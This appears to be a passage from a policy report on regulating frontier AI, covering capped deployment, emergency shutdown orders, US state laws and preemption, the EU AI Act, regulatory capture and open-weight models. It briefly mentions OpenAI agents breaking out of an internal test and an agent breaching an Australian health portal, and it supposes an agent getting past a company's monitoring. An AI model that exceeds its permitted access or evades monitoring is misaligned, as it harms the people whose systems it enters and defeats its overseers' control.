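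Officials would first have to measure scale. They could count a model's users, if it runs on its developer's servers, or measure the computing used to train it. But a cap on users wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking out of an internal test, and a cap on computing becomes looser as developers learn to build better models with the same amount. For open-weight models, officials would have to apply the cap before publication, because nobody can count the copies afterwards.

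Errors in measuring a company's scale could remove much or all of the benefit of a cap. In the two-year example, society's average gain is 50 minus the company's scale in the first year, provided that the scale is at least 20. If officials thought a company was at 20 when it was really at 40, society would gain an average of 10 instead of 30. If the company was really at 50, the cap would be no better than a ban.

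Officials would also have to interpret the evidence correctly. Suppose that one time in four, an unsafe technology looks safe after the first year and officials raise the cap to 100. The average result falls from +30 to +15. If they miss the danger half the time, the average falls to zero.

A year of use may reveal very little about the risk of rare catastrophes. At the rate of learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, a year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one only from 20% to about 19%. If the first users are carefully chosen partners, their good behaviour is also weak evidence of what criminals would do with the same model. For dangers like these, officials would have to rely mainly on laboratory tests, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that such tests aren't yet good enough.

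Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof assumes that the company knows everything officials know, and perhaps more. If an intelligence agency has secret information that the company lacks, the guarantee no longer follows, although officials could still tighten the planned cap in response.

The last difficulty is that a government can't easily bind foreign developers. It can bar them from selling at home, but Winter and Bullock argue that AI research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. Suppose foreign companies account for half the possible scale in the example, and they ignore the cap and go straight to 50. Suppose also that everyone shares the benefits and harms. If domestic companies go to 20, the total in the first year is 70 and the average result is −20, which is still better than −50 with no cap anywhere.

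Officials would then do better to hold domestic companies at zero for the first year, because they would learn the truth from foreign use anyway. This would raise the average result from −20 to zero. A government that cared mainly about its own industry's lead would strongly object to this advice, for the reasons Meta gives against delay. It would also have to trust the foreign companies' evidence. An agreement between governments would be much better, because capping everyone at 20 would restore the +30.

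### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out new products under official supervision, sometimes with temporary relief from certain rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the first in 2016 for financial products, and more than 70 jurisdictions had one by the early 2020s, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025).

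The EU AI Act requires member states to set up AI sandboxes. Buscemi and colleagues explain that in a sandbox, officials help a participating company interpret unclear rules and comment on its design and handling of risk. The company remains liable for any harm. It leaves with a report that it can use as evidence in later audits, and officials learn which rules cause trouble. This could make regulation more predictable, especially for small companies with few lawyers, without making it less strict.

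Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their hard limit to a regulatory sandbox, but European sandboxes are voluntary, so a developer that expects bad results can stay out and follow the ordinary rules. The hard limit would have to apply to every frontier developer, including unwilling ones.

### Limits on emergency powers

A speed limit reduces the chance of an emergency but can't rule one out. If officials discover the water-plant flaw, they need to act before a review is complete. A law can give them this power and still let companies foresee how officials may use it.

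The most useful limit is probably on how long an order can last. Suppose that taking a model offline costs its developer and users $50 million a day, and that a reported flaw has a 5% chance of leading to $10 billion of damage unless officials act. The expected damage is $500 million. A three-day order costs $150 million, so it is worthwhile if three days are enough to check the report. A thirty-day order costs $1.5 billion, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of damage is above 15%.

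The law could therefore let officials act on a reasonable suspicion for three days and require stronger evidence for each extension. A company would still face surprises, but it could estimate the longest shutdown it might suffer on weak evidence. The June directive had no end date, so Anthropic couldn't make even this estimate. But a strict deadline might force officials to let a dangerous model back online if their tests take too long. This is less likely if the government has already hired the testers, as Winter and Bullock recommend.

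Officials should also have to give written reasons, perhaps within a day of the order, so that the company knows what flaw it needs to fix. If the evidence is secret, officials could give the full version to a few employees with security clearance and publish a summary once the flaw is no longer dangerous. Written reasons also make it harder for officials to change their explanation later.

Someone outside the agency should then review the order. A judge with access to the secret evidence, helped by a technical expert who worked for neither side, could decide whether officials had met the legal standard. Anthropic's June framework includes a version of this. Court review also helps with the problem Kydland and Prescott identified, because a judge can hold officials to a promise that has become inconvenient.

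Review shouldn't suspend the first order automatically, or a company could keep a dangerous model online by filing a case. But the three-day limit would not constrain officials if they could renew the order indefinitely without a judge's approval. They could also avoid the procedure by sending another export-control letter, so the law would have to specify which power they must use when a model already on sale turns out to be dangerous.

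## Is one national law more predictable than many state laws?

California, New York and Illinois each have a law on frontier AI, but Congress has not passed one. AI companies often complain that they can't plan if every state writes its own rules. In a letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork of state rules" drawn from some of the 1,000 bills then before state legislatures. A trade group for app developers told S&P Global that small businesses lacked the resources for "50 different compliance regimes", though it admitted that the full economic cost was uncertain.

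Most bills never become law, so the three laws that states have actually passed are a better test of the complaint.

### The three state laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a revised version in March 2026, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. AEI groups the three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a company's written statement of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

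New York originally defined a large developer by its spending on computing. The March revision replaced this with California's revenue threshold and cut maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The deadlines in the table come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) and, for Illinois, *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* (2026). The Illinois fines and dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

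| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same | Much the same |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die | 72 hours from determining that it happened | 72 hours |
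| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties a year later |

DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar apart from the Illinois audits. A company could probably write one safety framework and publish it for all three states.

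### Where the laws differ

Two laws conflict in the strict sense if a company can't obey one without breaking the other. Nothing in the table conflicts in this way. A company that commissions the yearly audit and reports incidents quickly enough for the strictest state will also satisfy the other two.

It can be hard to work out which state is strictest. Suppose a developer's staff notice on 1 March that someone may have copied a model's weights, and conclude on 15 March that someone did. New York's 72-hour deadline would fall on 18 March. If California counts the first signs as the discovery, its 15-day deadline would fall on 16 March, two days before New York's. If discovery means the staff's conclusion, California's deadline would be 30 March. A careful company would report early to both states, which would occasionally mean reporting a false alarm.

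The state laws also differ in smaller ways. California protects employees who report dangers, and Illinois adds duties for handling such reports inside the company, but New York's final version omits whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. New York also charges large developers to help fund its oversight.

None of this looks very expensive for a company with revenue above $500 million. If the Illinois audit cost $2 million a year, it would take at most 0.4% of that revenue. The small businesses in the trade group's complaint are mostly exempt. In 2025 a start-up group also told S&P Global that the RAISE Act would burden start-ups with audits and transparency duties, but New York has since dropped the audits and reserved the heaviest duties for large developers.

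Lawyers describe the result differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it an "emerging patchwork", while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". Crowell & Moring's description fits frontier AI better. "Patchwork" suits state AI laws in general, which cover subjects ranging from chatbots for children to estate agents' use of AI.

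The state laws may diverge, however. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Ziosi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Trust but Verify* that much depends on how California implements its law. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. According to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*, the New York office may also accept federal rules in place of its own for incident reporting. That would bring the laws closer together if suitable federal rules existed.

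### Many small risks or one large one

More lawmakers create more chances of a surprise, but each surprise may do less damage. Suppose a company makes a tenth of its American sales in each of ten states, and each state independently has a 5% chance of banning its model next year. The company has a 40% chance of losing at least one state, but only about a 1% chance of losing three or more.

If only Congress could ban the model, and the chance of a ban was also 5%, the company would have a 95% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of losing everything. The average loss is the same. A single national law makes a year without any ban more likely, but it also makes the worst outcome more likely. In the theory of waiting, companies postpone investment because of the worst outcome, so a company deciding whether to build a data centre might prefer ten separate states.

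The example slightly understates the risk of state regulation. States copy one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and California could do more damage than its share of sales suggests because several leading developers are based there.

### Where preemption stands

Preemption means that a national law displaces state laws on the same subject. Congress can preempt state laws by statute. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, but can put pressure on the state that passed it.

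President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. The order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow or roll back legislation, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, but it didn't stop the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify objectionable state laws and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal consumer law would override them. Neither had done so by April, which left states "in a holding pattern", according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*.

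The Justice Department had more success in court. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April to block a Colorado law on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days after that the court blocked the law. The federal campaign against the patchwork of state laws had made state law harder to predict, since a business that had spent a year preparing for the Colorado law saw it blocked less than three weeks after xAI sued.

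In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law that would override state AI rules without creating "any new federal rulemaking body", according to Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The request did not itself change any law, and Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) advised companies to prepare for overlapping state and federal requirements.

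Members of Congress have since produced several drafts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers one that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Courts would have to decide whether that phrase covers, for example, a state law requiring audits of a developer's safety framework, since such audits concern both how the developer builds a model and how it releases one. If the ban began in early 2027, it would end in early 2030, well within the life of a data centre begun now.

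Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Congress had passed none of these drafts by early December. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects members of the new Congress to want stricter rules than the president does, and notes that any bill must survive his veto. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Athena Smith (2026) thinks the midterm elections could lead to a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Developers must therefore prepare for the New York and Illinois laws in January while Congress considers cancelling them.

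### When should Congress override the states?

Supporters of immediate preemption want one rulebook as soon as possible. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal law is worth having only if it overrides state laws, because the country's experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork is costly and confusing. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asks Congress to block some state laws temporarily "while a durable national framework is developed". Its signatories want "a single, predictable standard", but companies would have no replacement for the blocked state laws until Congress finished the framework.

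OpenAI prefers what it calls reverse federalism, in which state laws lead towards a national one. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wants states to pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard in practice. He lists three common elements: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. The Institute for Security and Technology explains that Congress would then write these into federal law and preempt the states.

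This would give companies a good idea of what the federal law would contain, so they could start complying before it existed. It works only if the states add nothing to the common standard. Lehane warns against "policy creep", and says states shouldn't manage national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews. Yet in September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one to designate independent organisations that assess AI risks and another to regulate AI auditors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) explained that OpenAI would rather have Congress require such assessments, but that states should act until it does. "Harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place," he added. Updating the requirements is sensible if the danger is growing, but it also means the common standard will keep changing.

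Critics doubt that OpenAI will wait for strong national rules before seeking to preempt state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, points out that the company's president helps fund a super PAC, a political campaign group, that wants to preempt state AI laws. If the super PAC succeeded before Congress agreed on strong national rules, the states' work would be lost instead of becoming the national standard. However, OpenAI's official position has changed considerably since its 2025 letter, and it now asks for mandatory federal requirements.

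Anthropic's June framework sets a harder condition, opposing preemption unless Congress enacts a law at least as strong as the strictest measures the company proposes. Even then, Anthropic wants federal law to displace state law only on the subjects Congress has chosen to regulate, such as testing for catastrophic risks. It also wants courts to resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour and people to remain able to sue under state law.

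Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has said that a uniform federal approach is better than a patchwork of state laws. But Anthropic opposed a 2025 proposal to bar state AI laws for ten years because it offered no federal alternative. The Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1.

Anthropic's version would be less predictable than full preemption in one respect, because juries in Texas and Ohio might disagree about what a careful company would have done. In return, no area of risk would lose its state rules until federal rules replaced them. A company that cares mainly about knowing its release date might accept this trade, since lawsuits usually come after release.

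### What fills the gap

Preemption without a replacement would remove the rules written for frontier AI, but officials and injured people could still use older, more general laws. A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) calls this kind of preemption "deregulation by another name" and expresses doubt that its supporters really want clarity. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress doesn't usually preempt state law without a federal replacement, and that deciding on the federal rule often helps clarify which state powers should be preempted.

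Without that help, judges would have to work out the boundary. The White House's proposal refers to state laws that place an "undue burden" on AI, a phrase with no established meaning in preemption cases, according to Just Security. Suppose Congress banned such laws and Illinois argued that its audit requirement wasn't unduly burdensome. A developer would have to choose between paying for an audit it might not need and breaking a law that might still be valid. Appeals could last for years, and courts in different parts of the country might disagree.

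General-purpose agencies can also intervene. The FTC enforces a law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and Congress wrote that law long before frontier models existed. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

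A developer can't easily tell from the FTC's legal standard what it requires of a model. If a company says that its monitoring is effective and an agent then gets past it, the company may have been deceptive or merely wrong. The FTC can decide which only after investigating, with no set deadline, and a new majority of commissioners might decide differently. A company can at least challenge an FTC order in court, which makes this process more predictable than the informal request that delayed GPT-5.6. A statute on frontier AI could instead say what monitoring a company needs and when it must report a failure.

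The FTC investigation is limited evidence against preemption, because Congress hasn't preempted state AI laws and the FTC acted while California's law was already in force. A strong federal AI law wouldn't necessarily prevent such investigations unless Congress narrowed the FTC's powers. The investigation does show that a company is still subject to federal regulation even without specific federal rules.

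State officials also have general powers. A coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June, while the White House and Congress were discussing limits on state AI laws in exchange for support on children's online safety, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). If Congress preempted only laws written specifically for AI, it would remove the clearer rules, and states could continue investigating companies under older, vaguer laws.

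### Europe's single law

Many American companies say they want a single written law for a large market. The European Union has one in its AI Act, which applies in all 27 member states. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group.

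These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for a single violation, so misunderstanding the law could cost it far more in Europe.

Companies had known the starting date for a year, but the details came late. A voluntary code of practice explaining how developers could comply was due by May 2025. The Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. Most leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty.

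Some uncertainty remains about which incidents companies must report. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the duty to report serious incidents depends on a single definition. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. If an AI agent enters a government database, reads some records and leaves, it is unclear whether that counts. OpenAI hasn't said whether it told European officials about its agent's breach of an Australian health portal in June 2026. The code sets deadlines of two to fifteen days depending on the harm, but these are little help to a company that doesn't know whether it must report an incident.

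The dates changed for other parts of the Act. Rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or assessing borrowers, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. EU lawmakers agreed on a delay in May 2026, less than three months before the original deadline. Most of these rules will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices will apply from August 2028.

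Frontier developers gained little directly from the delay, because the EU did not change the starting date for its rules on general-purpose models. Businesses that had prepared early for the high-risk rules lost out. Suppose a maker of recruitment software spent €10 million to be ready by August 2026, while a rival waited and will spend the same amount by December 2027. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the rival saves about €1.2 million by paying sixteen months later. It can also build to the finished standards, while the early company may have to redo some of its work.

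Early preparation may still have helped the company find faults in its software, and cautious customers may trust it more. Experience with European rules can also be an advantage, as the IMF's study of share prices suggested. But a company that has seen one deadline move has reason to doubt the next, much as owners of American power plants put off buying scrubbers while a court considered the sulphur rule.

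Keeping the original date wouldn't have solved the problem, because companies would have had to obey rules without the standards that explained them. The Commission first proposed to start the high-risk duties a fixed time after it confirmed that the standards and guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Under that plan, companies would have known what to do before the duties began, but they wouldn't have known the exact start date in advance. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so companies know when the duties start but have no guarantee that the standards will be finished by then.

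## Do predictable rules favour the largest companies?

Large companies can cope with a moved deadline or an unfinished standard better than start-ups can, because they have more lawyers and cash. Some critics argue that the largest AI companies want new rules because the rules would hurt smaller rivals more. If the critics are right, even a predictable rule could mainly protect the companies that helped to write it.

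### How a company can gain from a costly rule

Economists explain regulatory capture by comparing what each side has at stake. Suppose a rule would raise the profits of three companies by $50 million each and cost three million customers $60 each. The customers would lose $180 million in total, more than the companies would gain. But few people will spend a day fighting over $60, while each company could sensibly spend several million dollars on lobbying. Officials also rely on the industry for information, and some hope to work in it later. Rules can therefore come to favour an industry even without bribery.

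A rule can raise a company's profits by keeping competitors out. Suppose compliance costs every AI company $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $100 million. If both normally keep a fifth of their revenue as profit, the larger company loses 0.5% of its profit and the smaller one loses all of it.

The larger company might even gain from the rule. If ten of the smaller companies closed, they would leave $1 billion of yearly sales for others to win. A large company that won 15% of those sales would make an extra $30 million in profit, more than the rule costs it.

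David Sacks, objecting to Amodei's plan, also argues that costs can multiply with the number of models. VandeHei and Allen quote him as writing that big labs can absorb fixed costs especially well "when their product is a single model family". Suppose a rule requires a $400,000 assessment of each model. A business with fifty custom models that earn $2 million each would pay $20 million, or 20% of its revenue. A frontier developer might pay $400,000 to assess a model that earns billions.

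These examples concern how strict a rule is, but companies also have to pay to find out what it means. If a vague law made every company spend $5 million on legal advice, and clear guidance cut that to $500,000, the smaller company would save 4.5% of its revenue and the larger one about 0.02%. Making a rule clearer without making it stricter should therefore help small companies most. But officials often make a rule clearer by adding detailed requirements, which may cost a small company more than it saves on lawyers.

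### What the critics object to

Sacks wants fewer burdens on AI companies. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September he challenged the idea that they need the government's approval to slow down. The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that don't. Still, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed its next model, and that both it and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have little reason to delay its own model first, though a market leader can withstand a short delay.

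Lotz also quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. This makes it less likely that he wants a weak national law to protect Anthropic from stricter state laws. But it doesn't answer Sacks, because extra state rules would add to the costs of any small developer that wasn't exempt.

The newspaper columnist Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that "capture" is the wrong word. It suggests that an industry takes over rules somebody else wrote, whereas he regards big business as "the father of the regulations". His objection would apply even if every official were honest. Anthropic's role in drafting federal legislation partly supports his view, but companies also know things about their models that lawmakers need to know.

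Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" shouldn't be left to ensure that AI is safe, according to The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026). He objects to who is in charge, which would be a problem even if compliance cost nothing. Five days after the directive that shut down Anthropic's models, Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, presented the alternatives as "sovereign AI or digital serfdom". Cohere has a commercial interest in the question, because a government that wanted to depend less on American suppliers might well buy from it.

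Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission now at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, wants stronger public oversight. "Power does not regulate itself," he writes in *The empty national AI policy framework*, where he asks whether the rules will be written by democratic institutions or by the companies that wield AI's power. But he has criticised licensing as impractical and anti-competitive, while calling for standards and a dedicated regulator to enforce them. In December 2025 he took part in an event where Brookings scholars warned that AI might repeat the internet's consolidation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025).

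AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone, according to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord is quite predictable for the companies because they decide what it requires.

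Sacks fears that small companies won't be able to afford to comply with the rules, while Wheeler fears that the rules will be too weak to constrain large ones. A public agency that inspected only the largest developers would largely satisfy Wheeler and Gomez. It would also spare small companies the costs Sacks described, though he might oppose it for other reasons. Removing the rules would satisfy Sacks but worsen the problem Wheeler describes.

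The critics' motives are open to question too. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from the campaign group Revolving Door Project, accuses Sacks, a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments, of steering policy to benefit the industry. Brookings discloses that it receives donations from Google, Amazon and Meta. None of this shows that either critic is wrong about what a particular rule would do.

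### What the evidence says about new companies

The studies of medical devices, Europe's privacy law and share prices after the AI Act proposal suggest that unfamiliar rules favour experienced companies, which gives the charge some support. But none measured whether the largest companies gained a bigger share of the whole market.

Safety expectations can also make it easier for new companies to enter a market, if they fall more heavily on established ones. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, built a mathematical model of this effect. An incumbent and a newcomer each train an AI system, and the incumbent must make its system safer to avoid damage to its reputation, because the public and officials watch it more closely. Competition then works as follows:

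1. Each company has a set of training questions without answers.
2. It decides what share of the questions to label with the most useful answer and what share to label with the safest. For a chemistry question, the most useful answer might give every detail and the safest might leave some out.
3. It trains its system on the mixture and tries to get the best performance that its safety limit allows.
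4. The newcomer can enter the market once its system performs at least as well as the incumbent's.

The incumbent has to use more of the safe answers, which makes its system less useful. If the newcomer has no safety limit, it can catch up with a finite amount of data even when the incumbent has an infinite amount. The newcomer needs more data if the safest answer is usually also the most useful one, because the incumbent then gives up less usefulness.

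When the incumbent has a finite amount of data, its advantage grows more slowly than its data does. For settings based on language models, Jagadeesan and colleagues find that the amount of data a newcomer needs at first rises in proportion to the incumbent's data, then as its 0.75th power, and eventually stops rising. In the middle range, if the incumbent's data grows sixteenfold, the amount the newcomer needs grows only about eightfold.

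The newcomer loses this benefit as the two safety standards converge. If the incumbent has unlimited data, each halving of the gap between the standards multiplies the data the newcomer needs, by roughly eight at first and by about fifteen once the gap is smaller. With no gap, the newcomer could never catch up. A uniform safety standard could therefore protect the incumbent even if complying required no lawyers, auditors or paperwork.

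That is awkward for supporters of uniform standards, because in the model being allowed to cut corners is what helps the newcomer. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* calls for an enforceable agreement on "uniformly applicable safety standards" because companies might otherwise cut corners in a "race to the bottom".

The model is simplified, since both companies fit straight-line relationships to data, and it gives the amount of data a newcomer needs but not the harm its less safe system does. For everyday faults, such as an occasional rude answer, society might accept lower standards from a newcomer in return for more competition. For frontier dangers it probably shouldn't, because a start-up's system that helped someone make a pathogen would be as dangerous as a Google system that did the same. Lawmakers could give small companies simpler forms, longer deadlines and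 free advice without letting them release more dangerous systems.

### Exempting small developers

Revenue thresholds remove most of the burden in the earlier example. The main duties in the three state laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a company earning $100 million is exempt from them. For a company just above the threshold, a $20 million cost would be 4% of revenue, which is substantial but unlikely to put a healthy company out of business. Anthropic's June framework would also exempt most start-ups, so Sacks's objection is much stronger against a plan without such thresholds.

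An exemption can still discourage growth. A company with $499 million in revenue that keeps a fifth as profit makes about $100 million. If slight growth ended its exemption and compliance cost $20 million, its profit would fall to about $80 million, and it would need $600 million in revenue to make $100 million again. It might choose to stay small or sell itself to a large developer, which already has the compliance staff and would pay little extra. The exemption could increase concentration through such sales.

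Lawmakers can reduce this problem by phasing in the cost as a company grows. For example, they could charge five cents for each dollar of revenue above $500 million, until the charge reached $20 million at $900 million. A company would then always earn more by growing. This works for fees but less well for safety measures, since a company can't protect just a quarter of its model's weights from theft.

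The bigger weakness is that revenue indicates what a company can afford, not how dangerous its model is. A start-up with rich investors could train a frontier model before it had sold anything. Lawmakers could address this by exempting small companies only from the paperwork, or by adding a spending threshold, as Anthropic's framework does.

### Paying for the tests

If the government ran the tests, small companies wouldn't need to hire expensive evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It would cost about $100 million a year, at $20 million per developer. But paying for it from general taxation would subsidise some of the richest companies in the world.

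A levy on revenue would be fairer. At 0.1%, a company earning $20 billion would pay $20 million and one earning $100 million would pay $100,000. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests that developers should pay for shared testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons, while public-interest institutions run the evaluations. This would stop a developer from choosing its own examiner, although companies that pay for the tools may influence what the tools measure.

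A small developer that failed a free test would still have to pay to retrain its model or build better safeguards, which may cost far more than the test.

### A rule can help incumbents and still be worth having

Suppose a safety rule weakens competition and raises prices, costing customers $500 million a year. It also reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.2%, which prevents $800 million of damage a year on average. The public gains $300 million a year, even though the largest companies make more money. A rule therefore isn't necessarily bad just because a company would profit from it.

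But the public might do better under a rule that exempted small companies from some of the requirements. If the exemption cut the cost to customers to $100 million and left the chance of disaster at 0.3%, the public would gain $600 million. Critics of regulatory capture are most useful when they point to a rule like this, which gives nearly the same protection with less harm to competition. If a company opposed the cheaper rule without a good safety reason, critics would have much better evidence about its motives.

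### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case because they help small companies compete, but nobody can recall them after release. A business that can't afford to train a frontier model can download one, adapt it and run it on its own computers. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models because people can customise them in ways that leave few safeguards.

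The dispute doesn't simply divide large companies from small ones. In July, Cohere and most of the biggest AI companies signed a letter from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supporting open-weight models (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). Anthropic didn't sign. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits when more people run their own models.

The same pre-release test gives less protection for an open model than for a closed one. Suppose both pass, but each has a hidden flaw that criminals use to do $10 million of damage a month. If the closed model's developer fixes the flaw after a month, the damage is $10 million, compared with $360 million if people keep using copies of the open model for three years. Officials therefore have good reason to demand more evidence before an open release, even though this would be harder on companies whose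 business depends on openness.

Officials could apply the stricter standard only to open models with dangerous abilities, which would exempt most small custom models. Testers would have to remove the safeguards before measuring those abilities, because criminals could remove them after downloading the model. Officials might also ask the developer to offer the model on its own servers for ninety days before publishing the weights. That would reveal some faults while the developer could still fix them, but a small company might struggle to pay for the servers.

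Foreign models limit what these rules can achieve. If people can already download an equally dangerous model from China, stopping an American company from publishing one prevents little harm and helps its foreign competitors. It would make sense to compare each new model with those already public, so that the first company to reach a dangerous ability would face the strictest test and smaller companies that followed could publish more freely. But one careless release anywhere in the world would lower the standard for everyone.

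The US government has so far taken a different approach. In early August it agreed a voluntary review framework with leading developers that appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The exemption spares companies trying to catch up from some obstacles, but some open-weight developers fear it will lose them business because customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

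### Is discretion any better for small companies?

Officials with discretion could help small companies by ignoring a harmless start-up that a badly written rule would cover, or by giving it more time when it ran into trouble. But a company that wants such treatment has to get an official's attention, which is also expensive. A Washington office costing $2 million a year takes 0.01% of revenue at a company earning $20 billion and 2% at one earning $100 million.

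The August framework shows how discretion can exclude small companies. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended the briefing and that officials hadn't clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The government didn't plan to publish the framework, so companies that weren't at the briefing couldn't read what little officials had decided. Some companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model.

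People with very different views on regulation objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook known only to tech companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the work, "where it can be seen and questioned".

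Access to officials also matters in emergencies. In June, Amazon's chief executive could telephone the Treasury secretary, and Anthropic could negotiate with senior officials. The founder of a ten-person company probably couldn't have done either. Yet Anthropic's size didn't prevent the shutdown, and its bad relations with the Pentagon may have hurt it. Officials with discretion seem to favour companies they trust, which are often but not always large.

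A large company can also survive a mistake more easily. Anthropic went on to a record share sale after the June shutdown. A start-up with one product and two weeks' cash would have gone out of business before officials changed their minds.
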